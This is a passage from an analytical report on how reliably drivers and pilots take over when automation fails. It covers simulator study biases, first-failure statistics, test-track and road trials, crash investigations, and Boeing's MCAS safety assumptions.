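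The time budgets also seem unrealistic. De Winter and colleagues doubt that sensors can reliably recognise a hazard 233 metres ahead, as the car in the motorway example has to, and they ask why a car that could do so wouldn't brake or steer round the hazard itself. They acknowledge that a car could use a map instead of sensors to anticipate roadworks or an exit, and could then give 20 seconds' notice or more. Real requests may therefore be less urgent than experimental ones. In these cases experiments would overestimate crash rates, and they would also underestimate takeover times, because drivers take longer to respond when they have more time.

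The experiments are also brief, which is the best-supported premise and the one that matters most for first failures. In the 91 studies for which De Winter and colleagues could find a driving time, the average was 50.9 minutes and the median 36, including practice. Drivers had little chance to become drowsy, and many took over several times.

De Winter and colleagues doubt that an ethics review board would allow a typical takeover experiment in a real car without extreme precautions, such as inflatable obstacles. They ask why the public should be able to buy a car that researchers couldn't test this way. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because an experimenter stages a hazard for every participant, while an owner might drive for years without meeting one. But the ethical restrictions do explain why so little evidence comes from real cars.

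De Winter and colleagues also question the originality of takeover research, since researchers had studied drivers' braking times for decades before automated cars, including the effects of expectation, age, urgency and mental load. Only five of the 119 publications in the meta-analysis cite the standard review of that work, published by Marc Green in 2000. One objection is that results from manual driving may not apply to automated driving. De Winter and colleagues answer that if results depend so much on context, researchers should be using real cars instead of simulators. However, studies of manual driving can't show what months of automation do to a person's attention or skill. The older work does support De Winter and colleagues' concern about practice effects. Zhang and colleagues report that Green had warned that most braking studies tested each person repeatedly, which would shorten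 the measured times.

De Winter and colleagues suspect that researchers keep using the standard experiment because it is convenient. A time budget of five to seven seconds produces an exciting but manageable manoeuvre. With a shorter budget, some participants would crash and provide unusable data, and with a longer one, takeover times would vary too much to compare conditions easily. This doesn't make the results wrong, but if researchers choose budgets that nearly everyone can meet, they will learn little about the minority who respond too late.

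### Forewarned drivers

Forewarning almost certainly makes measured takeovers too fast. Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021), in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, reviewed 36 papers and found that almost all described a practice drive, usually with switches between manual and automated driving. They consider this training essential because it reduces learning effects, but it usually leaves the first takeover unmeasured.

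What participants know also varies between studies. Some researchers explained the system's limits in full, while others didn't tell participants that the automation would fail. Many papers don't report how much participants knew or how far they trusted the system, so a safety analyst often can't tell how forewarned they were.

Soares and colleagues describe an experiment by DeGuzman and colleagues in which one group of drivers encountered a known limit of the system and another encountered a malfunction. The known-limit group looked at the road more before the failure and took over faster. The groups differed in the kind of failure as well as in what they could anticipate, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the error than for its size.

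### How often a takeover is someone's first

Frequent failures shift the figures in the same direction. In an experiment that Kühn describes, each driver faced five takeover situations in drives of around five minutes. Frequent takeovers give drivers practice and may also keep them awake. Soares and colleagues cite work by Bourrelly and colleagues suggesting that taking control removes the fatigue that builds up while the car drives itself.

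A simple calculation shows how different the mixture of first and later takeovers could be in ordinary use. Suppose a system needs a takeover once per 1,000 hours and each owner uses it for 300 hours a year. Over five years, the expected number of takeovers per owner is:

λ = 300 × 5 ÷ 1,000 = 1.5

If takeovers occur at random and independently of each other, the number each owner experiences follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of having none is e^(−λ), so:

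P(at least one) = 1 − e^(−1.5) ≈ 0.777

Each owner with at least one takeover has exactly one first takeover. The share of all takeovers that are someone's first is therefore:

share = (1 − e^(−λ)) ÷ λ = 0.777 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 52%

A group of 1,000 owners would experience about 1,500 takeovers, and 777 of these would be first takeovers. In an experiment with six takeovers per person, only one in six (17%) is a first takeover.

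| Setting | Expected takeovers per person | Share that are first takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Five years' use, one takeover per 100 hours | 15 | 7% |
| Five years' use, one per 1,000 hours | 1.5 | 52% |
| Five years' use, one per 10,000 hours | 0.15 | 93% |
| Experiment with six takeovers each | 6 | 17% |

The experiment has too few first takeovers to represent a system that rarely needs help, though it has more than enough for one that often does. As automation improves, first takeovers make up a larger share of all takeovers, so figures from repeated takeovers represent the system less well.

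The mixture of first and later takeovers affects the share that are too late much more than it affects the average takeover time. In the earlier example, 10% of first takeovers and 1% of later ones were too late, which came to 2.5% of all takeovers in the experiment. With the five-year mixture, about 5.7% of takeovers in service would be too late. If first takeovers also take a second longer than later ones, as in the meta-analysis, the average takeover time in service would be only about 0.35 seconds longer than in the experiment.

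The 52% figure is based on the assumptions that every owner is new to the system at the start, keeps it for five years and faces the same constant rate of takeovers. But some people drive on much more difficult roads than others and will account for a large share of the later takeovers. If owners' rates varied according to an exponential distribution with the same average, first takeovers would make up 40%. The share also falls over time, from 86% in the first year to 26% in the fifth. A safety case for a newly launched system should therefore give first takeovers more weight than the five-year figure suggests.

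Counting each kind of failure separately raises the share of takeovers that count as first failures. If the system had ten equally common kinds of failure, 93% of takeovers would be the owner's first of that kind. Which share to use depends on how well experience with one kind of failure prepares the owner for another.

The calculation also assumes that drivers are practised at every takeover after their first. At one per 1,000 hours, takeovers are on average more than three years of driving apart, and drivers may have forgotten most of what they learned by the next one. Reweighting an experiment's results can correct the proportions of first and later takeovers, but not the difference between a forewarned volunteer's first takeover and one that surprises an owner after two years.

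### Hours instead of months

The effect of long exposure is harder to predict, because people pay less attention as they get used to a system but may also learn to handle it. A few researchers have tested the same drivers on several days to see which change matters more.

In *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers' Behaviour* (2019), Large, Burnett and colleagues had 49 people make a half-hour commute on five consecutive days. The car drove itself for about 20 minutes of each journey, while people could do what they liked. Normally, they got a warning to prepare 60 seconds before they had to take over, and a request to resume control 10 seconds before. On Thursday, bad weather led to an unexpected takeover, with an urgent alarm and only 10 seconds' notice.

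Over the week, the share of time drivers spent looking at the road fell from about a third to under 20%, yet they steered better after taking over. On Monday, the average driver drifted more than two metres to the left and was still out of the lane after ten seconds. On Thursday and Friday, drivers stayed within the lane, with the smallest deviation of the week coming after Thursday's emergency.

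Large and colleagues suspect that the alarm made drivers more alert. Practice could also explain the result, since everyone had taken over three times that week and become familiar with the simulator's steering. A useful comparison would be a group whose car parked itself at the end of the first three journeys, because those drivers would have the same exposure by Thursday but no practice at taking over.

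*Repeated Usage of an L3 Motorway Chauffeur* (Metz, Wörle and colleagues, 2020) followed 31 drivers through six sessions and about eight hours of simulated motorway driving. The time budget for taking over was 15 seconds. The share of time drivers spent looking at the road fell from 30% to 20%, levelling off by the fourth session, while the share they spent on tasks that occupied their hands rose from 32% to 63%.

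Their takeovers showed no steady trend across sessions. Drivers generally took three to four seconds to switch off the automation and were slowest in the second session. Expert raters judged a larger share of takeovers to be good or perfect in the first session than in any other, although these differences could easily be due to chance. This is weak evidence against a first-failure effect, because Metz and colleagues averaged each driver's takeovers within a session, and each session they compared included two to five requests. They also think the requests may have been too few or too easy to reveal a change.

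For studying rare failures, however, the takeover requests were very frequent. Drivers rated 433 takeovers in the four shorter drives, about 14 per driver or one every nine minutes. The multi-day studies therefore exposed people to automation for longer but did not give them a long period without takeovers.

The levelling off suggests that attention may settle within a few hours of use, in which case an experiment can reproduce that part of long exposure. But stability from the fourth session to the sixth can't show what happens after six months. Changes also appeared in a four-week road trial of partial automation, described in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*. In two of the three groups, drivers were more likely to be distracted or take their hands off the wheel later in the trial than at the start.

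Longer sessions also reveal behaviour that short ones seldom capture. Wörle and Metz (2023) report that about half the participants in a repeated-use simulator study fell asleep while the car was driving, which the researchers had not expected. Sleep was rare in the 20-minute automated drives of Large and colleagues. A sleeping driver is likely to be in the slow tail of takeover times, but a 36-minute experiment with several takeovers will hardly ever include one.

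It is less clear whether tired but awake drivers take over more slowly. Bourrelly and colleagues found longer reaction times and sharper avoidance manoeuvres after longer automated drives. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues also note in *Automation Aftereffects* that longer automation seems to have worse after-effects in simulators. But De Winter and colleagues cite studies lasting 1.5 to 3 hours in which drivers became tired but still took over quickly. They point out that drivers in these experiments also get faster through learning, which can hide the effect of fatigue.

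Researchers can get round this by making participants tired before they arrive. UDV, the German insurers' accident research organisation, asked half the participants in a Level 3 driving experiment to sleep no more than five hours the night before and to avoid caffeine. They then drove between 8 p.m. and midnight with no side task to keep them alert. A design like this can test a tired driver's first takeover without earlier ones serving as practice.

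### Watched but safe

Participants know they are being recorded, which might make them more careful than they would be alone. The multi-day studies suggest that this effect is limited at Level 3. Metz and colleagues tracked drivers' eyes while an experimenter took notes, and the drivers still looked away from the road most of the time, although they were allowed to. At Level 2, looking away breaks the rules, so observation is more likely to improve behaviour and make the measured miss rates too low. None of these experiments compared watched drivers with unwatched ones, so they give no estimate of the size of the error.

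The absence of danger probably biases results in the opposite direction. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may see less reason to respond quickly in a simulator because they perceive less risk than on a road. People might also fall asleep more readily when a crash can't hurt them. Both effects could make drivers look slower than they really are, so a safety case that corrected only for surprise and practice might be too pessimistic.

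In the meta-analysis, average takeover times are similar in simple and elaborate simulators. We might expect them to differ if realism had a large effect.

| Equipment | Mean takeover times included | Average | Standard deviation of the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low fidelity: desktop simulator or ordinary monitors | 81 | 2.67 s | 2.39 s |
| Medium fidelity: car cabin or wide view | 268 | 2.84 s | 1.33 s |
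| High fidelity: moving simulator or real car | 171 | 2.57 s | 0.95 s |

Fidelity also had no significant effect when Zhang and colleagues controlled for other features of the studies, such as urgency and side tasks. But the means varied much more among studies that used low-fidelity simulators, so the result of one such study may be a poor guide to the results of others.

Soares and colleagues seem to contradict this. They used an algorithm to sort 150 mean takeover times into four groups of similar experiments. The group with mostly simple experiments and low-fidelity simulators had an average takeover time of 1.55 seconds and no crashes. The other groups' averages ranged from 2.54 to 3.18 seconds.

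The simple experiments differed in more than their equipment. About 53% of the observations in that group involved no side task, and another 20% let drivers choose whether to do one. In 73%, drivers received no takeover request, so they may have been watching for trouble. The group is also small. One table in the paper lists 57 takeover times for it and another lists 15, but only 15 is consistent with the published overall average. The group's crash rate of zero is based on four observations.

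Zhang and colleagues' finding is therefore the better evidence on fidelity, because their model separated fidelity from the other differences. But it doesn't show that simulator results match those on real roads. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and even the most elaborate simulator doesn't put drivers in danger. Measuring the effect of danger requires direct comparisons between simulators and real driving.

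### Imposed tasks and willing volunteers

In most of the experiments with side tasks that Soares and colleagues reviewed, drivers had to do the task. Some researchers encouraged them to prioritize it, for example by awarding points in a game. Only five studies let drivers choose, at least in some conditions. Requiring the task could make takeovers slower in experiments than on the road, where drivers can stop what they are doing when the traffic looks difficult. Metz and colleagues found some evidence that drivers adjust their attention in this way. Their drivers looked at the road about five percentage points more of the time when the car was overtaking than when it was staying in its lane.

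However, activities that drivers choose can be more absorbing than those imposed on them. More than 80% of the drivers in the five-day study used their phones. Some worked on laptops or used several items at once, and some had to take off their reading glasses before they could drive. In the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, drivers were holding a device in only 108 (23%) of the 479 conditions for which this information was available. If half of all drivers in real use were holding one when a request came, the 1.33-second delay that the meta-analysis found for holding a device would make the average takeover time about 0.4 seconds longer than in the experiments.

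An imposed task can also speed up takeovers by keeping drivers awake. Soares and colleagues describe an experiment by Blommer and colleagues in which drivers had to do side tasks to prevent boredom but stopped before the critical event, so they were neither sleepy nor distracted when they had to act. Imposed tasks can therefore make takeovers faster or slower than they would be in real use, depending on whether drivers would otherwise be watching the traffic, typing a message or falling asleep.

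Researchers often use volunteers who are easy to recruit. Across the four groups of experiments that Soares and colleagues identified, the average age ranged from 36 to 39 and the average sample size from 24 to 35. The participants in the five-day study were mainly staff and postgraduate students at the University of Nottingham. Zhang and colleagues found that participants in simpler simulators tended to be younger, probably because universities recruit students.

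Age may matter less than expected, since Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of it on takeover time. Other kinds of selection are more worrying. People who feel ill in simulators drop out, as three of the original 52 did in Nottingham. Metz and colleagues used only people who had completed extensive simulator training, partly to avoid this sickness. Ordinary experiments also seldom include anyone who is drunk or has been awake all night.

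Differences in how drivers watch the road can greatly affect safety. Soares and colleagues report an experiment by Zeeb and colleagues that classified drivers as low, medium or high risk by how they watched the road. The high-risk drivers collided in 45.0% of cases and the low-risk drivers in 15.2%. If careful people are more likely to volunteer, an experiment could estimate the average takeover time fairly well and still greatly underestimate the share of very slow takeovers.

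### What comparisons can still show

The best defence of simulator experiments is that a comparison between two designs can be right even when both sets of takeover times are wrong. If the lack of danger slows everyone by half a second, it won't change the difference between two warning sounds. Zhang and colleagues similarly say that the direction of an effect may carry over to real driving even if the times do not.

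In Thursday's emergency in the five-day study, for example, drivers whose display had shown the condition of the car's sensors all week had looked at the road and put a hand on the wheel 2.1 seconds sooner than drivers without the display. Both groups had the same exposure, the same number of earlier takeovers and the same emergency, so the difference is good evidence that the display helped, even if neither group's times would apply on a real road.

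The defence fails if a design helps beginners and practised drivers by different amounts. In the 2017 familiarisation study, for instance, explaining takeover requests beforehand improved drivers' first takeover more than their second. Averaging six takeovers per person would understate the benefit of that kind of help, and it could overstate the benefit of a complicated display that is useful only after practice.

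A safety analyst also can't use a comparison of two designs to work out how many drivers will respond too late. The comparison can support an argument that a new design is at least as safe as an existing one if the existing one has a good record on the road, but there is no such record for the first system of its kind.

The other strong defence is that real first failures are too rare for most researchers to study. At one takeover per 1,000 hours and 300 hours of use a year, about 26% of new owners would have their first takeover within a year. Showing a miss rate below 1% requires 300 first takeovers with no misses. To observe 300 first takeovers of any kind, a researcher would have to follow about 1,160 new owners for a year. For a kind of failure that accounted for a tenth of takeovers, the researcher would have to follow about 10,000. A manufacturer that collects data from its customers'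 cars might manage this, but a university laboratory almost certainly couldn't.

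## Test tracks, public roads and crash records

Researchers check simulator results by putting drivers in real cars, mostly either on closed test tracks, with obstacles that are harmless to hit, or on public roads, with a hidden human standing in for the automation. Drivers in these studies did well when the car asked them to take over in good time, but more than a quarter crashed when the automation failed without warning.

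### Hitting an obstacle in plain view

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested 106 Volvo Cars employees, none of whom worked on automated driving, on a Swedish test track. For 30 minutes, mostly at 70 km/h, each supervised a car that followed another car, steering and keeping its distance almost perfectly. The lead car then swerved around a stationary obstacle, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag. The drivers could have glimpsed the obstacle more than ten seconds earlier, but the lead car then hid it until about three seconds before they reached it.

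For 76 of the drivers, the car neither braked nor gave a warning. Twenty-one of them (28%) hit the obstacle. With a sample of this size, the true share could be from about 19% to 39%.

These drivers knew that they had to supervise the car. Sixteen had read a two-page manual that said so. The other 60 had half an hour of training, usually between a day and two weeks before the drive. The training explained that the system does not detect some obstacles and that the driver must brake or steer around them. Five of the 16 drivers who read the manual (31%) crashed, as did 16 of the 60 who had the training (27%).

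The phrase "eyes on threat and hands on wheel" in the paper's subtitle doesn't fit all 21 crashes. Only 30 drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel. Nine of them crashed, and seven of those nine were holding the wheel 15 seconds before the collision. Of the 30 drivers with the same training but no such requirement, seven crashed. The requirement therefore showed no benefit, although it might still help when a car suddenly steers the wrong way.

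In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) reviewed the videos of the same 76 drivers. All but one looked at the road throughout the last two seconds. But among the trained drivers, six of the 16 who crashed looked away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with three of the 44 who didn't crash. Inattention therefore probably contributed to some of the crashes.

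About a third of the drivers who crashed never touched the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked. Most of the trained drivers who crashed said they had realised too late that they needed to act. Of the 46 drivers who reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the situation, 21 crashed, while none of the 26 who reported low trust did. These results fit the idea that disbelief delays the response to a first failure. But the drivers rated their trust afterwards, and someone who has just driven into a rubbish bag may report high trust to explain why they did nothing.

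Some drivers also said hitting the obstacle probably wouldn't have been dangerous, and two of the five untrained drivers who crashed had deliberately done nothing. People would presumably take fewer chances with a real lorry, so the crash rate might be lower on a road. On the other hand, 30 minutes is a short time to learn to rely on a car.

The 28% comes mostly from first failures. For the 60 trained drivers, the obstacle was the first failure of the drive. The other 16 had already experienced one 15 minutes earlier, when their car drifted into the next lane, and six of them did nothing about the drift. The fairest comparison is between drivers who met the rubbish bag and were not required to keep their hands on the wheel.

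| Drivers who met the rubbish bag | Earlier failure | Preparation | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First failure | None | Half an hour of training | 4 of 15 |
| Second failure | Lane drift | Two-page manual | 5 of 16 |

These results show no sign that the earlier failure helped, but the groups were tiny and their preparation differed. The two failures were also of different kinds, so this isn't a proper test of the first-failure effect. Some drivers may even have learned from the drift that they didn't need to act, because the car steered itself back after 8 to 18 seconds if they did nothing.

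### The same obstacle after a request

*It's about time!* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022) repeated the scenario with the inflatable car and 48 other Volvo employees. This time, 33 used automation that let them read or use a phone and then prompted them to take over. The other 15 used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead but leaves the steering to the driver.

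| System | Notice before reaching the inflatable car | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised automation, trained drivers (2018 experiment) | None | 8 of 30 |
| Automation with a late request | 9 s | 0 of 17 |
| Automation with an early request | 18 s | 0 of 16 |
| Adaptive cruise control | None | 0 of 15 |

Drivers who got the early request began steering an average of 3.2 seconds before they would have reached the obstacle, compared with 2.5 seconds for the late request and 2.8 seconds for cruise control. In the 2018 experiment, the drivers who crashed began steering a second or less before reaching the obstacle, if they steered at all.

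This is good evidence for early requests, but it can't establish a low failure rate. With no crashes among 33 drivers, the true rate could still be as high as 9%. Three of the 16 drivers who got the early request needed ten seconds or more to switch off the automation. Two failed to press the steering-wheel buttons properly on the first try. The third had her feet up on the seat and had to put away a phone and a notebook. Pipkorn and colleagues acknowledge that these drivers would probably have responded too late, or even crashed, with only nine seconds' notice.

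The researchers assigned drivers to the groups at random. If those three drivers would have been slow in either group, the chance of all three landing in the early group was about one in ten. The lack of such cases after the late request may therefore be partly due to luck.

All 33 participants had also practised switching the automation on and off several times, so the takeover in the experiment was not their first, though the obstacle that followed was unfamiliar. A new owner who has never used the buttons might struggle more often.

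In another track experiment, on the after-effects of automation, Pipkorn and colleagues had 17 drivers take over before a narrow passage marked with cones, once after 4.5 minutes of automated driving and once after 14 minutes. The takeover request came 9 to 11 seconds before the passage. Everyone took over and nobody crashed, but the drivers had already driven through the cones twice by hand, so the result provides little evidence about takeovers before an unfamiliar hazard.

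### Why a request makes such a difference

In a silent failure, the only sign that the driver needs to act may be that the car is doing nothing, which is also how a working car looks just before it brakes. At 70 km/h, a car braking at 8 metres per second squared needs about 24 metres to stop, so the driver has to start braking at least 1.2 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. In the 2018 experiment, the obstacle reappeared about three seconds before the car would reach it. A driver who waited one second to see whether the car would respond had 0.8 seconds left to react and start braking. Steering can still work if the driver starts slightly later.

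A request removes this uncertainty. The drivers in the 2022 experiment had to hold down two buttons to switch off the automation, and a voice then told them to drive the car. All but one of the 33 later said they had understood they needed to act. The drivers using cruise control understood this without a request, because they had been steering all along. A clear division of work between driver and car may therefore prevent some of the confusion that a request resolves.

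Requests also give drivers time to get ready. Drivers in an earlier study had needed up to six seconds to switch off a similar system, so the late request came six seconds before the leading car swerved. By the time the obstacle appeared, every driver had taken control. In most simulator experiments, the request and the hazard appear together, so drivers have to put down the phone and avoid the crash within the same few seconds.

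However, a request helps only with failures that the car detects, and in the track experiments the researchers knew where the obstacle was. A safety case therefore has to estimate how many failures will be silent:

share too late = s × P(too late, silent) + (1 − s) × P(too late, requested)

Here *s* is the share of failures that are silent. Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of failures are silent, and that drivers respond too late to 28% of those and to 1% of requests. They would then respond too late to 2.35% of all failures, and 60% of those failures would be silent. The 28% comes from drivers whose job was to watch the road, and a Level 3 driver who is reading would probably do worse.

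### From the simulator to the road

Simulator experiments had found that drivers steer late and sharply after automated driving. In *The automation effect* (2020), Pipkorn and her colleagues reported much smaller effects on a test track, but they had changed both the setting and the timing of the takeover request. They considered the timing the more likely explanation. If they are right, the simulators may have been realistic enough, and the experimenters gave drivers too little time.

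Eriksson, Banks and Stanton compared the two settings more directly in 2017. One group of drivers supervised automation in a simulator, and another supervised a Tesla Model S on real roads. The distributions of their takeover times correlated strongly, which suggests that simulators can reproduce the general pattern. But the times were shorter on the road, as Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026) note in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*. Both findings can hold because two distributions can have similar shapes even if one set of times is longer throughout.

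Simulators may make drivers look slower than they are in routine takeovers. This result doesn't show whether the same is true in emergencies, because drivers in both groups were supervising the car and had no hazard to avoid. It also doesn't show how either group would have coped with an unexpected failure. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers responded later to hazards when supervising automation than when driving, so the direction of that effect doesn't seem to depend on the setting.

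On public roads, a hidden driver can control the car until the participant takes over. Pipkorn (2022), in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, reports that everyone in her road studies responded to the takeover requests. But for up to 15 seconds after a request, they looked at the road ahead less than they did when driving manually. A driver who takes over in five seconds may therefore still be paying too little attention ten seconds later.

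Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite two studies on real roads in which people took over faster as they completed more rides. This is evidence that practice also affects takeovers in real driving, at least when the requests aren't urgent.

In their own study, Bazilinskyy and colleagues took eight Dutch driving assessors, who train driving examiners, into real traffic jams. The assessors sat in the back of a car behind a partition, with a dummy steering wheel and a live view of the road on a screen. A professional driver in front imitated a Level 3 system. Each assessor's ride lasted 73 minutes on average. Together they received 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent requests, about one every seven minutes per assessor. They also made 43 takeovers without being asked, often because the car was leaving a large gap or holding up traffic.

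The assessors kept checking their mirrors and watching the traffic, although the system allowed them to look away. When a request had no visible cause, several searched for one, which could take up time in an emergency. These results show more about how experts think about takeovers than about how well drivers perform them. The assessors pressed buttons but never gained control of the car, and the researchers did not report takeover times. At most eight of the 88 requests could have been an assessor's first. One assessor attributed his constant alertness to his professional background, and another doubted that ordinary drivers would check their mirrors as often.

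### Test drivers who expect failures

Companies testing automated cars in California have had to report disengagements, when the automation switches off or the test driver takes over. The early reports also had to give the time between the car's alert and the test driver taking manual control. Vinayak Dixit and colleagues analysed these reports in 2016 and found an average of 0.83 seconds, less than a third of the 2.72-second average in the meta-analysis of takeover experiments.

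That figure comes from professional drivers who were warned to expect failures, in prototypes that fail often, so nearly all the takeovers come after a driver's first. The timing also starts with an alert, so the figure leaves out failures that happened without one. Even so, Dixit and colleagues found that reaction times rose with the distance driven, which suggests that experience with a system can slow trained drivers too.

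A crash in Tempe, Arizona, showed that test drivers can also stop watching the road. In March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents in the US, reconstructed the last few seconds before the impact.

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The car's sensors detect Herzberg, but the software keeps changing its classification of her and does not predict that she will cross the car's path |
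| About 1 s | The test driver looks up at the road |
| 0.2 s | The car sounds an alert |
| 0.02 s | The test driver takes hold of the steering wheel |

The NTSB concluded that the driver had been looking at her phone for much of the trip. It also criticised Uber for supervising its test drivers poorly and doing too little to counter complacency. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

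The driver took over about 0.2 seconds after the alert, presumably in response to what she saw. The alert came far too late to help, yet the takeover would look excellent in a table of reaction times.

### Crashes with driver assistance

Drivers of ordinary cars with Level 2 systems have no training as test drivers and may use the system every day for years. Pipkorn points out that NTSB reports on several of their crashes all describe a lack of driver engagement. In a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016, a Tesla using Autopilot drove under a lorry crossing the road. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time.

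Some such crashes are not the driver's first experience of the failure. In March 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot in Mountain View, California, steered out of its lane and into a barrier where two roads divide, killing the driver. He did not brake or try to steer away, and the NTSB concluded that he had probably been distracted by a game on his phone. The car had steered towards the same spot at least twice in the preceding weeks, and he had corrected it each time. The fatal failure was therefore at least his third of the same kind, and knowing that the system could fail there had not kept him watching the road.

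In April 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that had covered 956 reported crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. For 109 crashes, the investigators had enough data to judge how long the hazard had been visible. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those 59.

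Many of these drivers thus had about as much time as participants in simulator experiments, who nearly always manage to take over. The main difference is probably that the drivers received no request to take over. Issuing one would often have been difficult, because the system had not recognised the hazard.

Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, raises the same problem. NHTSA began investigating it in 2024 after two fatal crashes into stationary vehicles at night. In January 2025, the agency reported that Ford had designed the system not to respond to stationary objects when travelling at 62 mph or above, to avoid braking for false detections. At those speeds, the car would neither brake for a stationary object nor warn of it, so the driver was the only safeguard. In October 2025, NHTSA opened another investigation, into reports that Teslas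 using the Full Self-Driving system had run red lights or entered the wrong lane. The agency asked, among other things, whether drivers had enough warning or time to step in.

### The missing denominator

These investigations show that people sometimes fail to take over even when they have plenty of time, but can't show how often this happens. Calculating a miss rate also requires the total number of automation failures drivers encountered, and crash records contain almost nothing about the ones they handled.

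The 211 Autopilot crashes illustrate the problem. The totals below are invented.

| Comparable hazards that Autopilot did not handle | Share that ended in one of the 211 crashes |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21% |
| 10,000 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02% |

The crash records are equally compatible with the first row, which would be alarming, and the last, which would suggest that drivers are a very reliable backup. Similarly, the 59 crashes in which the hazard was visible for at least five seconds don't show that five seconds is too short, because drivers who used that time well mostly didn't crash and so aren't in the records.

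Crash counts are also incomplete. NHTSA noted that Tesla mainly receives data from crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or a similar device, and that airbags deploy in only about 18% of crashes reported to the police. The records may therefore omit minor crashes, such as when a driver reacts late and scrapes a barrier.

Manufacturers could fill some of the gap by recording every takeover, but many takeovers have nothing to do with a failure. Tesla drivers interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* said they had accidentally switched the system off by moving the wheel, or that it had switched itself off because they forgot to nudge the wheel. Counting these as successful takeovers would make the miss rate look far too low.

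The best responses are the hardest to count, because an attentive driver who brakes early for a stationary lorry leaves no evidence of whether the car would have braked by itself. To classify that event, an engineer would have to replay the sensor data and work out what the automation would have done next. Finding the rate for first failures would also require each driver's history, including any similar failures they had experienced in a previous car or while someone else was driving.

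There are few Level 3 takeovers to record. Bazilinskyy and colleagues report that some manufacturers have recently paused their Level 3 systems because of weak demand, high costs and the narrow conditions in which the systems work. With few such cars on the road, it could take years to record even about 300 first takeovers, the number that would support a miss rate below 1% if none were missed.

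## How takeover figures enter certification

Regulators have to approve a design before its users have met any failures, so they can't wait for flight or road records to show how people respond. Manufacturers therefore assume a response and use it to classify how dangerous each failure would be. If people can easily handle a failure, it counts as less serious and the machine needs less protection against it. So an optimistic assumption about people can lower the standard for the hardware and software.

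### The pilot in Boeing's safety analysis

The Boeing 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Boeing countered this with software called MCAS. When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor showed a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. The pilot could stop or reverse the movement with trim switches on the control wheel. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

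The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines how Boeing analysed the danger of MCAS acting when it shouldn't. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the resulting movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. Boeing also expected them to take "immediate action" to relieve the extra force on the control column by re-trimming, and to follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off the stabiliser's electric trim motor. Boeing made the same assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA requirements and guidance.

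On this basis, Boeing classified unintended MCAS operation in normal flight as "major", the second-lowest of four categories. Under the FAA's numerical targets, a major failure may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a catastrophic one only about once in a billion. The assumption about pilots could therefore change the required reliability by a factor of up to 10,000.

Boeing checked the classification by having pilots fly an engineering simulator that moved the stabiliser as MCAS would. The trim wheel turned, the column became heavier and the nose dropped. Boeing did not simulate a faulty sensor, because it wanted to know how pilots would respond to the movement whatever its cause. In March 2016, Boeing revised MCAS to act at lower speeds as well. Pilots evaluated the hazards in the simulator again, and the classification stayed the same.

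On the real aircraft, a false angle-of-attack reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. Neither the simulator tests nor the safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed included these effects. The tests therefore showed how pilots respond to a moving stabiliser when nothing else seems wrong. The NTSB doesn't report response times from the tests or how often each pilot met the failure, so the tests can't be used as evidence about first failures.

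### What the crews faced

The NTSB used the preliminary accident reports to compare Boeing's assumptions with what happened on three flights. On each flight, the left angle-of-attack sensor gave a much higher reading than the right one.

| Flight | Difference between sensors | Response to MCAS | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | About 20° | Trimmed against several activations, switched off the trim motor, switched it back on, then off again | Landed |
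| Lion Air 610, October 2018 | About 20° | Trimmed against more than 20 activations, but did not fully counter the last few | Crashed, killing 189 people |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 2019 | About 59° | Trimmed against two activations, then switched off the motor, which was apparently on again before the final dive | Crashed, killing 157 people |

The stick shaker started at about the moment of take-off on all three flights, and the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots were already dealing with an apparent stall and unreliable instruments when MCAS first pushed the nose down. An attentive pilot could easily have thought the heavier control column was part of the same problem.

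On the Ethiopian flight, MCAS moved the stabiliser for nine seconds, and the captain began trimming against it about three seconds after it stopped. His first trim input therefore came about 12 seconds after the movement began, which is hard to describe as immediate re-trimming. This delay is not comparable with the time a pilot takes to notice an autopilot failure, because the captain was already flying by hand and may have pulled on the column much sooner.

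Response times also explain little about the Lion Air accident. The crew countered MCAS repeatedly, so a table of reaction times might have recorded more than 20 successful responses, but they never stopped it from activating again. A safety case that counted each activation as a separate takeover would have shown a very high success rate until the last minute of the flight.

The two Lion Air flights also show why it matters whose first failure an analyst counts. The aircraft had the same fault on consecutive flights, but the crews were different. The first crew's experience could help the second only if someone passed on what had happened and what had worked.

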